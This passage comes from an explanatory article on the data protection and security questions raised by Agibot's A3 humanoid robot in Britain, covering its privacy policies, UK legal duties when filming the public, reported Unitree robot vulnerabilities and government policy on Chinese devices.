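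In both policies, Agibot promises to store data in the user's own region where reasonably practicable. For people in the EU, that means the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The listed regions also include North America, the Middle East, South-East Asia and Japan, but not the United Kingdom. Agibot may well treat British customers as European, but it doesn't promise that in its policies.

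The promise about storage also has exceptions. Technical staff in China may access personal data in "exceptional circumstances" for troubleshooting, support and service improvement. Service improvement is a broad reason for exceptional access, since companies always want to improve their services. The terms for European customers go further, allowing processing in China "in some cases", and the LinkSoul policy adds Singapore. Shi's statement is therefore accurate for most stored data at best.

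Data can reach China without being stored there, for example when an engineer in Shanghai opens a file held in Frankfurt. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without sufficient protection. TikTok said it would appeal. A British customer should therefore ask Agibot where it stores the data and who can open it.

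The South Korean part of the LinkSoul policy names the companies that receive data. Alibaba's cloud business in Singapore stores it. Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity receive voice data to recognise commands, transcribe speech, generate answers or search the internet. Agibot's Shanghai company can receive data for technical support. Under the policy, Agibot keeps Korean customers' interaction data for three years after they stop using the service, and product-improvement data for five. Agibot doesn't give the same details for Britain, so a visitor who asks an A3 for directions in London can't tell from the policy which companies will receive the question.

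The customer's contract is with the local partner, but both policies make Agibot's Singapore company responsible for the data, except in the East Asian markets that have their own Agibot companies. It would be sensible for a British venue to get written answers from the partner and Agibot before using a robot around the public.

### What a business must do before it films the public

Data protection law lets a business film shoppers with a robot, but requires it to have a good reason, tell people about the filming, collect no more than it needs and delete the recordings when it no longer needs them. The shopping centre decides why the robot is there, so it will normally be a "controller", the organisation responsible for the data. If Agibot uses the recordings to develop products, it also becomes a controller for that purpose.

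In its policies, Agibot mostly justifies the processing as necessary to perform a contract. That can cover a customer who opens an account, but not a shopper who walks past and has no contract with Agibot. For shoppers, the centre would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests instead, which means weighing the benefit of the robot against visitors' privacy. It would be fairly easy to justify using the robot to show people round a building, but much harder to justify sending images of their faces to the manufacturer to improve its products.

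Before a large-scale, systematic use of cameras in a public place, the business must also assess the risks to people's privacy in writing. For an A3 in a shopping centre, the work would involve roughly these steps:

1. List what each camera and microphone records, and whether the robot stores it or only uses it for a moment.
2. Find out which companies receive it, and in which countries.
3. Switch off anything the job doesn't need, such as face recognition for a robot that only dances.
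4. Put up signs that visitors can read before they come within range, with the name of the organisation responsible and its purpose.
5. Set a date for deleting recordings, and choose somebody to answer requests from people who want a copy.

The regulator's guidance on video surveillance treats recording conversations as more intrusive than recording pictures, but a talking robot has to listen. The least intrusive method would be for the robot to listen only after a visitor greets it, and to delete the audio once it has answered. At a noisy event, a clip-on microphone for the presenter would be even better, because the robot would pick up much less from everyone else.

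Facial data used to identify people is especially sensitive under British law, so a business usually needs explicit consent to use it. Putting up a sign doesn't get that consent from a crowd. In 2024 the British data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to check employees' attendance, because less intrusive methods were available. A shop that wants its A3 to greet regular customers by name could ask them to scan a loyalty card instead.

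Agibot says in both policies that its services are not intended for minors and that it will delete any data it finds it has collected from children. But a dancing robot in a shopping centre or school would attract children, so a business using one there can't solve the problem by copying Agibot's wording into its own privacy notice.

Sending data to China or Singapore requires more paperwork. The British government hasn't recognised either country's data protection as adequate, so a business normally needs a risk assessment and either a British transfer agreement or a British addition to the EU's standard clauses. Agibot's policies mention only the EU's clauses. They name "William S", presumably Shi, as the company's representative in the EEA. They name no representative in Britain, although foreign companies that offer services to people there or monitor them often have to appoint one. Agibot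 could fix these gaps fairly easily by adding a British section like those it has for South Korea and Japan.

### What security researchers have found

The best-known security problems involve Unitree's robots. In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's older Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that could let outsiders see through its cameras and control it over the internet. Unitree replied that attackers had obtained a key to another company's service, and said it had shut the service down.

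In September that year, the same researchers published a weakness in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. A nearby attacker could take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others within range. The researchers said Unitree had stopped answering them before they published. Unitree later said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers.

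Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, separately examined the G1 and found that it sent information about its condition and sensors to servers in China every five minutes without notifying the user. Alias sells security products for robots, so it benefits when customers worry, but other researchers can check its measurements. The finding is limited to the G1 and the software it was running at the time. It doesn't show that Unitree or the Chinese government used the information to spy on anybody.

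Nobody appears to have published a comparable examination of the A3 or X2, so the absence of reported problems does not show that they are secure. Agibot writes its own software, so its robots may not share Unitree's faults. The A3 Ultra's cybersecurity certificate is some evidence that Agibot took security seriously, but a certificate applies to a particular product and may not cover a weakness that a later update introduces. In its policies, Agibot promises reasonable protection and notice of any breach, and adds that absolute security is impossible.

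The A3 has its own SIM cards, so it can send data without using the venue's network. If it used the building's Wi-Fi instead, the venue's technicians could put it on a separate network and see which servers it contacted. A cautious customer could ask the hire firm to remove the cards and connect the robot to a monitored guest network, though the robot would then depend on the venue's Wi-Fi to hold a conversation.

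### The British government and Chinese devices

The British government has restricted some Chinese technologies in specific settings, but doesn't appear to have followed the American restriction on new foreign-made humanoids. In 2020 it ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. In November 2022 it told departments to stop installing surveillance cameras at sensitive sites if the makers were subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

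That instruction was about surveillance systems, so it doesn't mention humanoids. But Agibot is a Chinese company, and the A3 has a camera, microphones and a mobile connection, and can walk around a building. A security officer at a ministry or military base would have good reason to apply the same rule to it, even if Agibot has no wish to help the Chinese state. MERICS notes that many Chinese robotics firms try to keep away from military and security work, but Beijing's policy of combining civilian and military technology may make such ties harder to avoid.

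Shops, hotels and universities face no such instruction, and the law on device security gives them little help. Since April 2024 the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer products. Manufacturers must also provide a way to report security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. These rules probably do not cover a robot sold only to businesses, but they could if Agibot also sold the same product to households.

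In May 2025 the government asked for views on a code of practice for connected devices in businesses, and on whether it should eventually become law. Until such rules are in force, a customer can write the consumer requirements into the hire or purchase contract. A promise of security updates for the A3's three-year design life would be a reasonable minimum, since the robot will probably still be in public use after Agibot has moved on to a newer model.
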